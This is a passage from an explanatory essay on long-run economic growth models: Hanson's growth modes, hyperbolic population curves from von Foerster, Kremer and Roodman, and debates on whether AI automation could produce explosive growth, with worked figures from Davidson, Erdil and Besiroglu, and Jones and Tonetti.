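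The doubling time of 6.3 years is therefore doubtful, and so is the claim that the speed-ups were consistent. In the 2004 essay, Hanson writes that each mode grew 150 to 300 times faster than the one before. For industry, this is true only at its eventual doubling time of about six years. At the 15-year doubling time he gives for the past century, industry grew 60 times faster than farming.

The speed-up from hunting to farming is also uncertain. Hanson's doubling time of 224,000 years for the hunting era means growth of 0.0003% a year. Yet Zahid and colleagues, using radiocarbon dates, found that the foragers they studied grew about 130 times faster, at much the same rate as early European farmers. The human population could not have grown that fast for two million years, so Hanson's average for the whole era may still be right. But if growth was already near the farming rate before farming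 began, domestication did not cause a 246-fold speed-up.

Other radiocarbon studies support separate eras. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel collected research suggesting that growth rose sharply in several regions when intensive farming began. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected, in the discussion of the paper, that archaeologists may have dated "intensive" farming to the time when population started to rise, in which case the matching dates would prove little. Garfinkel also had doubts, and gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence could not distinguish separate eras from gradual acceleration.

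In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson moved towards a slower transition to farming. He now expected growth to have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, as it did between 1600 and 1900. He cited finds of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought possible, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds suggest that skills developed gradually, though they don't measure growth. They also contradict his earlier fit, which used a power of 2.4 and implied that the growth rate would not have doubled from its very low hunting level until about 8000 BC.

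David Roodman, who fitted his own growth model to similar data, raised a statistical objection in the same discussion. He wrote that Hanson never specified how far, and in what way, actual output could differ from his curve. Any curve fits if all the differences count as error. The errors from a good model should look random, but a poor model's estimates tend to stay too high or too low for long stretches. Hanson reports that his largest errors come from fluctuations lasting roughly 500 to 1,500 years, which is the kind of pattern Roodman warns about. The small difference between 1.7% and 1.8% is therefore a weak reason to prefer one version. Roodman's own smoother model also has trouble accounting for the Industrial Revolution, so he remains open to the idea that growth accelerates in separate episodes.

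Garfinkel doubts that growth within each era was steady enough to have a single rate. He thinks it more likely that growth was irregular, with a rough upper limit that rose when people started farming and again when they industrialised. Foragers, for instance, kept moving, so they could not accumulate much equipment or livestock. This would explain why growth became faster each time, but would give no reason to expect the next increase to be of similar size. Karnofsky agrees in *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern, but considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

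### Would the change be gradual?

If growth did become much faster, people might have decades to adjust or only months. To distinguish these cases, Christiano defined a gradual change, or "slow takeoff", as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The same should hold at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

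A doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year, so a slow takeoff would still be much faster than anything the world economy has experienced. Unlike in a fast takeoff, people would see several years of rapid growth before output began to double every year.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for past changes that would count as abrupt. On a page for which Daniel Kokotajlo is the corresponding author, it checked whether every doubling of world output in *n* years had followed an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. Most of its figures came from De Long's series. It found two apparent exceptions:

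- Output doubled in 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years.
- Output doubled in 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling in as few as 24,000 years. At the pace of the preceding period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

The years after 1300 came close. Output doubled in three centuries, after not doubling in the previous 1,200 years. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then declined, so part of the later growth was a recovery. The decline may not be real, because it depends on De Long's doubtful income figures for those centuries.

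The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, because growth increased in steps small enough to pass the test. This agrees with Hanson's early finding that the transition to industry was smoother than the one to farming, but conflicts with the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, which calls both changes sudden because each took much less time than output had previously taken to double. The transition to industry took a few centuries, which is short compared with the earlier doubling time of 900 years but long enough for output to double several times at intermediate speeds.

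The two farming exceptions depend on the least reliable part of the data. If the highest published estimate for 5000 BC is right, population grew from about 4 million to 20 million over the previous five thousand years, doubling about every 2,200 years. The doubling after 4000 BC would have had a precedent, and the abrupt change would have come earlier. If foragers generally had long periods of growth like those in the radiocarbon record, there may have been no abrupt change at all.

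Christiano accepts that there is a good theoretical reason for the shift to farming to have been abrupt. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, he divides food into what people find and what they grow. If the first hardly changes while the second grows steadily, total growth speeds up once farmed food becomes a large share. He thinks AI could work similarly. An automated sector that doubled every one to two years would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth when it reached a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points after another year or two. He still considers an abrupt change unlikely, partly because the automated sector would depend on the rest of the economy.

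*A slow takeoff might still look fast* calculates how fast such a sector would have to grow. Suppose AI can replace people completely, so that total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year once AI output equals human output. If each starts that year at 1, AI output rises to 3 while human output stays near 1, taking the total from 2 to about 4. But the total had already more than doubled over the previous four years, because AI output rose from almost nothing to match human output, which also grew a little, so the change counts as gradual.

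If AI output instead grew tenfold every year, total output would begin its first one-year doubling when AI output was only about an eighth of human output. With human output growing at 3% a year, the total would have risen by only about a quarter over the previous four years. The change would therefore count as abrupt, even though AI output had grown at a constant rate. In this simple case, the change is gradual only if AI output grows no faster than a little over threefold a year.

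Hanson's next mode would grow far faster than that. If the new sector doubled every 2.3 weeks and simply added to the existing economy, it would go from a thousandth of the size of the old economy to equal size in about 23 weeks. If it depended on the old economy as much as industry did, with a power of 0.094, its weight in growth would take about three years to rise from 10% to 90%.

Hanson's 2004 essay gives a year-by-year example of a transition as gradual as the industrial one. Growth is 6% in 2040, barely higher in 2041, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Output first doubles within a calendar year in 2045. Over the previous four years it grows by a factor of about 1.97, just short of the doubling that Christiano's criterion requires. The first twelve-month doubling would probably begin during 2044, and output would have grown even less in the four years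 before that. Hanson's gradual transition would therefore count as abrupt by Christiano's criterion. Hanson warns that people who live on wages might not have time to find another income if they waited to see the transition happen.

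## Has growth been accelerating all along?

Hanson's growth modes divide history into long periods of steady growth separated by accelerations. Other researchers think growth has been speeding up throughout, because a large economy grows faster than a small one. A single curve based on this idea fits most estimates for the past 12,000 years fairly well, but it reaches infinity in the 21st century.

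### A formula for world population

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, published a formula for world population in the journal Science. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

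*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, population roughly doubles each time the number of years left before 2026.87 halves. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, the one after that 25, and so on, so an endless series of doublings fits into 200 years. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level and the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

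The fraction 0.87 corresponds to about the 317th day of the year, 13 November, which falls on a Friday in 2026. The fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way, so choosing Friday the 13th was a joke. The table compares the formula with the estimates that Kremer (1993) used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* and with the 2020 figure given earlier.

| Year | Formula (millions) | Estimated population (millions) |
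|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 95 | 170 |
| 1000 | 187 | 265 |
| 1800 | 833 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,480 | 1,625 |
| 1960 | 2,790 | 3,019 |
| 1990 | 5,030 | 5,333 |
| 2020 | 26,600 | 7,800 |

For three decades after 1960, population was slightly ahead of the formula. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a note in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994, about halfway to the final date. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, population stopped following the formula around 2000.

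The growth rate had started to fall much earlier. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. In the formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.7% in 1970, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. Population was slightly above the curve in 1960, so it stayed above for about 20 years after its growth rate fell below the formula's.

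The good fit up to 1960 was also weaker evidence for the date than it seemed. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve with a different exponent fits the same history reasonably well but reaches infinity around 2100.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

Kremer supplied an economic explanation for the curve, which von Foerster and his colleagues had not done. He started from the fact that an idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. Two farmers can't use the same plough at once, but they can use the same method of ploughing. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions, and everyone can benefit from each of them.

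Kremer combined this with the assumption of a Malthusian economy. Suppose people produce output on a fixed amount of land:

output = *A* × *P*^*α*.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *P* is population, and *α* is less than 1 because crowding makes each additional worker less productive. Output per person is then *A* × *P*^(*α* − 1). In such an economy, population grows after each improvement in technology until output per person is back where it started, which happens when

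growth rate of *P* = growth rate of *A* / (1 − *α*).

The quantity 1 − *α* is the share of output that goes to landowners. If this share is a third, technology that is 1% better will eventually support about 3% more people.

The other half of the loop runs from people to technology. If *r* is the rate at which each person's inventions improve technology, then

growth rate of *A* = *r* × *P*.

Putting the two together gives

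growth rate of *P* = *r* × *P* / (1 − *α*).

The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which is almost exactly the pattern von Foerster and his colleagues had found. In Kremer's data, from a million years ago to 1990, annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. For the 1.6 billion people alive in 1900, this implies growth of 0.85% a year, and the actual rate for the following years was 0.83%. For the 4.45 billion alive in 1980, it implies 2.3%, compared with an actual 1.8%.

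In this theory, the population that matters is the number of people who share ideas, so the theory doesn't imply that countries with more people should grow faster than their neighbours. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but whose people could use inventions from all over the world and had the education and institutions to do so. Over thousands of years, ideas such as ironworking spread very widely.

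### The regions that the sea cut off

Kremer tested the theory on populations that had not shared ideas. Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised sea levels and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If the isolated regions began with similar technology and population densities, the largest should have had the most inventors and advanced the fastest.

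The table shows their positions around 1500, just after Columbus restored contact between the Old World and the Americas. The last column gives the density that Kremer's simple model implies when he sets it to match the Old World.

| Region | Land area (km²) | Population | People per km² | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
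| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 | – |

Larger regions had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer's source for the two islands, Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, calls Tasmania's isolation the longest in human history.

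Four regions can be ranked in 24 orders, so if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of this order was 1 in 24. With Flinders Island included, it was 1 in 120. But treating these odds as evidence that population mattered assumes it was the only relevant difference between large and small regions. Larger land masses also have more climates and species that people can domesticate, so they could have advanced faster even if every region had started with the same number of people.

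The model fits the regions' population densities less well than their order. It gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. It also reaches the Old World's density by 1500 only if research productivity is about six times higher than the world population figures imply. Kremer attributes part of the mismatch to poor data and differences in the land. The data are certainly poor for Tasmania. In 1833, the newspaper owner Henry Melville estimated that 20,000 people had lived there before Europeans came, which would make the island about 11 times as densely populated as mainland Australia.

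The comparison is reasonable evidence that isolation holds back technology and that very small groups can lose it, but much weaker evidence that growth rises in strict proportion to population.

### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar curve to total output and allowed for the effects of chance. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from the equation

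*g* = *s* × *y*^*B*,

where *g* is the growth rate of output, *y* is its level and *s* is a constant. The exponent *B* measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If *B* is 0, growth is the same at every size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *B* is 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate, as in Kremer's simple model. For the years since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output has therefore raised the growth rate by about 46%.

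Any *B* above 0 makes the curve reach infinity, and a short calculation shows when. If output rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by about *B*%. Since output is itself rising at the rate *g*, the growth rate rises at the rate *B* × *g*. It follows that 1/*g* falls by exactly *B* every year. Growth becomes infinite when 1/*g* reaches 0, which takes

1 / (*B* × *g*) years.

At 3% growth, 1/*g* is about 33, so the curve reaches infinity in 61 years if *B* is 0.55 and in 33 years if *B* is 1.

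Counting 61 years from 2019 gives 2080, but Roodman's median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The dates differ because his model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy, not from recent growth. For output to become infinite in 28 years with a *B* of 0.55, it would have to be growing by about 6.5% a year. It actually grew by about 3.7% a year after 2000, doubling in 19 years. The projected date therefore depends on growth soon returning to a curve it has already fallen well below.

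The full model adds a random shock to growth at every moment. A shock has lasting effects, because an economy that becomes larger by luck also grows faster afterwards. Roodman simulated 20 histories, each starting from an output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC. In one, output explodes to infinity by 3000 BC, and in some others it still has not done so by AD 5000. When the model starts from the actual output of 2019, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make an explosion avoidable. That probability is correct only if the equation continues to hold, so it does not measure how likely an explosion is in reality.

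Actual output since 10,000 BC stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths, which is a good fit. In a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each estimate, then simulated output up to the date of that estimate. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. The estimates for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier industrial growth. Since 1990, four estimates in a row have been low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered evenly. Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

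Still, the equation is a special case of standard growth theory. In the economist Robert Solow's model, growth settles at a constant rate because Solow assumed that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Roodman shows that growth can speed up if people instead invest part of their output in every input, because technology then improves along with everything else. Suppose an economy has one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. After a generation, investment has doubled every input. Twice as many workers and machines double the output, and better technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds four units of each input instead of one, tripling them from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36.

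### Why population left the curve

Kremer expected population growth to slow eventually, even without famine or environmental collapse. His simple model assumes that population adjusts immediately to better technology, which is realistic only while technology improves slowly. If land receives a third of output and technology improves by 1% a year, population must grow by 3% a year to keep incomes at subsistence. Human populations rarely grow faster than that, so once technology improves more quickly, population can't keep up and people become richer.

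Richer people have more surviving children when incomes are low, but tend to have fewer when incomes are high, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on each child's education. Population growth therefore rises with income at first and then declines. This fits the 1968 peak in population growth well. Kremer notes that recent growth fell below the earlier trend because of higher incomes, whereas earlier shortfalls came from wars and epidemics.

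Output kept growing after the 1960s, but more of it went to making people richer and less to supporting a larger population. As a result, the number of potential researchers stopped growing at an increasing rate. Richer societies can compensate for a time by training a larger share of their people as scientists and engineers. That share can't rise forever, so the number of human researchers must eventually depend on population size again.

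Kremer also considers a version by the economist Charles Jones, in which improvements become harder to find as technology advances, so technology can improve at a steady rate only if the population keeps growing. With the values Kremer infers from history, population growth of 1% a year supports technological growth of 2%, and population growth of 0.5% would support only 1%. If population stopped growing, technological growth would fall towards zero.

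The United States is harder to explain. Its income per person has grown an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, while its population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Roodman thinks this steadiness is more puzzling than the acceleration, because growth theory easily explains acceleration but produces constant growth only when economists assume it. Kremer's point about Belgium removes part of the puzzle, since Americans also use ideas from abroad. But the number of people worldwide who could contribute ideas grew several-fold between 1820 and 1968, and growth in American income per person did not speed up to match. This is hard to reconcile with a large *B*, at least for countries that already use the best technology.

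### Garfinkel's case for a single jump

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that, from the start of farming until the 20th century, the economic growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. He found very little support for it. The growth rate clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but in his view a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years.

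His main objection is that the early figures are unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Paul Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration in the discussion of the paper, agreed that a 50% error in the population estimate for AD 1 would be enough to change the apparent pattern of growth.

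The result depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. In Kremer's table, population grows from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 545 million in 1600. The average growth rate is 0.037% a year before AD 1 and 0.073% from then to 1600, so it seems to have doubled long before industrialisation. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million instead, the two rates are 0.042% and 0.047%, and the acceleration almost disappears. Most published estimates for AD 1 lie between 170 and 400 million, so Kremer's is near the bottom of the range, although his appendix reprints one of only 133 million.

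Even if the figures are accurate, growth seems to have responded less to size than either Kremer or Roodman found. A smooth curve through the first two numbers reaches 545 million people around AD 170 if *B* is 1, and around AD 690 if *B* is 0.55. It reaches that number in 1600 only if *B* is about 0.25. Plagues and conquests could account for some of the delay, and Roodman's model allows for such setbacks through random shocks. Garfinkel ran his own regression on the data up to 1700 and got a range for *B* of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with no acceleration.

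He also doubts Kremer's mechanism. Much of the growth before industrialisation came from clearing land and spreading existing crops and animals, which required few new inventions. And Kremer's model may not produce hyperbolic growth if recent data are used to estimate how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose, for illustration, that each 1% improvement in technology makes the next one 3% harder. If land receives a third of output, each 1% improvement supports a 3% larger population at the same income per person. The extra inventors then exactly offset the extra difficulty, so the growth rate stays constant.

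### Does it matter whether *B* is 1?

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of *B*. A *B* of 1 means that the growth rate rises in proportion to size, which is what Kremer found for population, but Roodman's estimate for output is only 0.55. Any *B* above 0 still means that growth accelerates and that output would reach infinity in a finite time. Evidence against a *B* of 1 therefore rules out only one speed of acceleration and leaves open whether growth has been accelerating at all.

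Garfinkel accepted the criticism. He had begun by testing a *B* of 1 and had only partly revised the paper to cover all values above 0. But he thought he and Roodman were asking different questions. Roodman wanted to extrapolate from the whole record, so he had good reason to include the industrial era. Garfinkel mainly wanted to test Kremer's explanation. Everyone agrees that growth rose after 1700, so that test depends mainly on whether growth was already rising before then. He added that a hyperbolic curve is often the simplest one that fits when a growth rate has recently jumped, and that he would expect most such jumps to be a single change rather than the start of an explosion.

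Christiano also objected that a model with three separate growth rates has more adjustable values than a single accelerating curve, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. It also fits the years since 1500 badly, because growth rose throughout most of that period instead of switching to a new rate. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. He pointed out that potatoes and maize from the Americas probably caused much of the population growth in the Old World after 1500, and an exchange of crops between hemispheres could happen only once.

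Neither side has reliable data for the centuries that would settle the question. Garfinkel's argument is stronger for the period before 1500, where the case for acceleration depends on a few guesses. But poor data can't show that growth was steady, either. *A note on historical economic growth* gives Karnofsky's view that the record fits accelerating growth reasonably well, though ambiguously.

### What each reading implies for AI

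If growth has been accelerating all along, it has slowed since the 1960s because people stopped turning additional output into additional people. Anything else that turned output into more inventors could restart the acceleration, and AI might do this. Roodman considers AI the most plausible source of another economic explosion, if the long-run pattern continues.

He doesn't expect output to become infinite, because inventions take time to spread and production uses energy and materials. When he added natural resources that production depletes, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He therefore reads the projection as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could change sharply in either direction. In a related model by the demographer Ronald Lee, growth can speed up indefinitely without output becoming infinite at any finite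 date.

If the Industrial Revolution was instead a single jump, the size of today's economy is no reason to expect faster growth. The case for explosive growth would then have to rest on what AI systems can do and how people use them. Garfinkel still thought that if growth has jumped twice before, another jump at some point is more likely than not, depending on one's starting assumptions, but he gave no date. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past.

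Better measurements of early growth could help decide between the two readings. In Kremer's table, population increased 85-fold between 5000 BC and 1500. With a *B* of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen about 11-fold over that time, apart from random shocks, whereas under a single industrial jump it need not have risen at all. Even rough data could reveal a difference of that size. Radiocarbon dates are the most promising source because they don't depend on the old guesses, but Christiano suspects they become misleading when people change how they live and what they leave behind, as happened with the adoption of farming.

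Christiano suggested measuring the wait for the next acceleration in doublings of output instead of years. At the growth rate of 2000 to 2019, output doubles about two and a half times in 50 years, roughly as many times as it did between AD 1 and 1700 in De Long's series. By that measure, 50 years without acceleration today are about as much evidence against the accelerating curve as 1,700 years without it would have been then.

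Future population trends offer another test of Kremer's mechanism. If the number of human researchers stops growing, Jones's version implies that productivity growth should gradually fade. If productivity instead kept growing at its old pace for generations, the link between people and ideas would look much weaker. The test would take many decades, and it would work only if AI contributed little to research in the meantime.

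## Could AI restart the acceleration?

Higher output once supported more people, who produced more ideas, but this link weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines that could do the work of people might restore it, because higher output would pay for more machines, some of which would do research. This is the strongest argument that AI would resemble the earlier revolutions in how it works as well as in size.

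Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets out the argument. It defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% would be the next tenfold step. The first two dates rest on the weak early estimates, so the series illustrates the threshold but is poor evidence that growth will reach it.

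### When output can buy workers again

Davidson argues that in the richest countries, more output stopped leading to more people around 1880. Tools and technology still accumulated, but a new machine adds little if nobody is free to run it, and growth in income per person settled at about 2% a year. If AI could replace people in both production and research, investors could add AI workers as they now add machines. Davidson expects, by default, that growth would then accelerate again.

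Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, turn this reasoning into a condition that one can check. They write output as

output = *A* × *K*^*β*,

where *A* is technology and *K* is everything that investment can build. Once machines can do all the work, *K* includes the workforce. The number *β* is the percentage by which output rises when *K* rises by 1% and technology stays the same. Research improves technology, but ideas become harder to find. From a study of the US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu take the estimate that a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually raises *A* by about 0.32%. Growth accelerates if

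*β* + 0.32 > 1.

While people do most of the work, investment can add only to capital, which receives about 30% of income in their figures. That puts *β* near 0.3 and the sum at 0.62, too low for acceleration. If machines can replace all workers, investment can copy every factory along with its workforce. The copies should produce as much as the originals, so *β* is close to 1. Doubling *K* would then double output directly, and better technology would eventually multiply it by another 1.25, making output 2.5 times as large. Acceleration requires only a *β* above 0.68, so growth would still accelerate even if the copies added much less output than the originals.

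Fast growth might not need better technology at all. In a second calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant and ask how cheap an artificial worker must be. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost per worker ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000,

where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. They assume that software could match the efficiency of the human brain, which performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, such a worker would cost about $15,000, and an economy would have to invest 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate.

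The result depends heavily on the brain estimate. At 10^16 operations a second, the worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would make up the difference in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the price of robots and the effect of a rush for chips on chip prices. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force.

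This route is also harder for AI than it was for farming. Farming raised total output mainly by supporting more people, who ate much of what they grew. Artificial workers would add to output only if people, firms or governments bought what they made, so the goods and services available to each person would have to increase enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this objection, but answer that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people in their country would multiply output many times even without new technology, if natural resources allowed it.

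Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The economists in a survey that Davidson cites were far more sceptical. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. The survey showed them only 20th-century growth rates and did not mention advanced AI.

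### One fast task and one slow task

The main objection is that machines may become extremely good at some tasks while others remain slow. A task might remain slow because it needs a person, as looking after a frightened patient at night does, or because it depends on a physical process that can't be sped up, such as the ripening of a crop.

Suppose that output depends equally on two tasks, each with productivity 1. Productivity then rises to *a* in the first task and stays at 1 in the second. If the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, output is 2 / (1/*a* + 1). If they combine as a geometric mean, output is the square root of *a*.

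| Productivity in the first task | Output, harmonic mean | Output, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

With the harmonic mean, unlimited productivity in one task only doubles output, and a tenfold gain already delivers most of that increase. With the geometric mean, a hundredfold gain raises output tenfold, and there is no ceiling. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for too little of another. It is 0.5 for the harmonic mean and 1 for the geometric mean, and any value below 1 produces a ceiling.

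Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links", because total output depends most on the scarcest of them. If tasks that account for a share *s* of costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*)),

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They use a *σ* of 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Thinking tasks that a person could do at a computer might account for a third of the economy, and unlimited productivity in all of them would raise output by just under a fifth.

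These examples assume that nobody changes jobs. In the two-task case, people and machines freed from the first task could move to the second. If they were as good at it as those already there, productivity in the second task would double and output would reach 4 instead of 2. Erdil and Besiroglu include this movement in their third argument, about a single large jump in output. If AI does nine-tenths of all tasks at almost no cost and everyone else moves to the remaining tenth, output rises 100-fold with a *σ* of 0.5. If that happened within about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year.

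With Jones and Tonetti's *σ* of 0.3, the same formula gives a 27-fold rise, which is still 39% a year if spread over a decade. Weak links alone therefore don't rule out explosive growth. Growth also depends on how many tasks remain, how quickly machines take over the others, and whether displaced workers can do the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu add that "almost no cost" is a strong assumption. If AI supplied only ten times as much work on each task as before, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated.

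They consider a *σ* as low as 0.3 implausible, but their evidence is about the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour across the whole economy, for which they cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. In Jones and Tonetti's model, that elasticity differs from *σ* because firms also respond to high wages by giving more tasks to machines. The two sets of numbers may therefore be compatible.

### Why the acceleration could be slow

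Jones and Tonetti also estimate that since 1950 machines in the US private business sector have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as quickly at the tasks they already did. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

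The weakest part of this estimate is the count of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines performed in each period. By this count, the automated share for private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation actually went half as fast, the advantage of machines over people could be as small as 0.1 points a year. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change.

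They then simulated the future in a model where machines gradually take over research as well as production. In one version, automation continues as it has in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with 2% growth. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

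The two versions are closer to the boundary than their results suggest. Growth feeds on itself and explodes if a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ is above 1. Φ is 2.06 in the computer version and 0.95 in the private business version, so a slightly higher estimate of past automation could raise it above 1 even in the slow private business version. The explosion might still be far off, because the economy would have to remove its weak links one after another.

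In the slow version, growth is also nearly the same for 75 years whether machines will eventually do all tasks or always leave 3% to people. Growth eventually explodes if machines do everything, but otherwise it falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year. Economists therefore could not tell from steady growth over the next few decades which path the economy was on.

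Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion in 2019, according to Jones and Tonetti. Bottlenecks can limit growth even after extensive automation, but growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that bottlenecks may not delay AI's harms as they delay its benefits. Large gains require strengthening almost every link in the economy, but someone could do great damage by using AI to break just one, such as the financial system.

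*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to how seriously each group takes weak links. Some of the disagreement is also about timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he expects automation to happen sooner than Jones is willing to assume.

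Governments could create weak links on purpose, for example by requiring a human lawyer in every courtroom or limiting how much computing a developer may use. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules would probably delay explosive growth but not prevent it, because to prevent it the rules would have to hold almost worldwide for decades despite enormous incentives to break them. They expect controls on AI to work about as well as controls on nuclear weapons, which have slowed proliferation but not stopped it.

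### From a tenth of a point to 30% a year

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Jones and Tonetti report both figures. The higher one is about the same as the Goldman Sachs forecast on the Council of Economic Advisers' list, but it is still far below Davidson's threshold.

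Most of the gap comes from how many tasks AI takes over, and how completely. The table shows four hypothetical cases, each spread evenly over ten years. The first is calculated by multiplying the share of costs by the saving, and the others by using the formulas above with a *σ* of 0.3.

| What AI does within ten years | Total rise in output | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Makes 5% of tasks a fifth cheaper | 1% | 0.1 points |
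| Does a third of tasks at no cost, and nobody changes jobs | 19% | 1.8 points |
| Does a third of tasks at no cost, and everyone displaced moves to other tasks | 78% | 6 points |
| Does nine-tenths of tasks at no cost, and everyone displaced moves to other tasks | 27-fold | 39 points |

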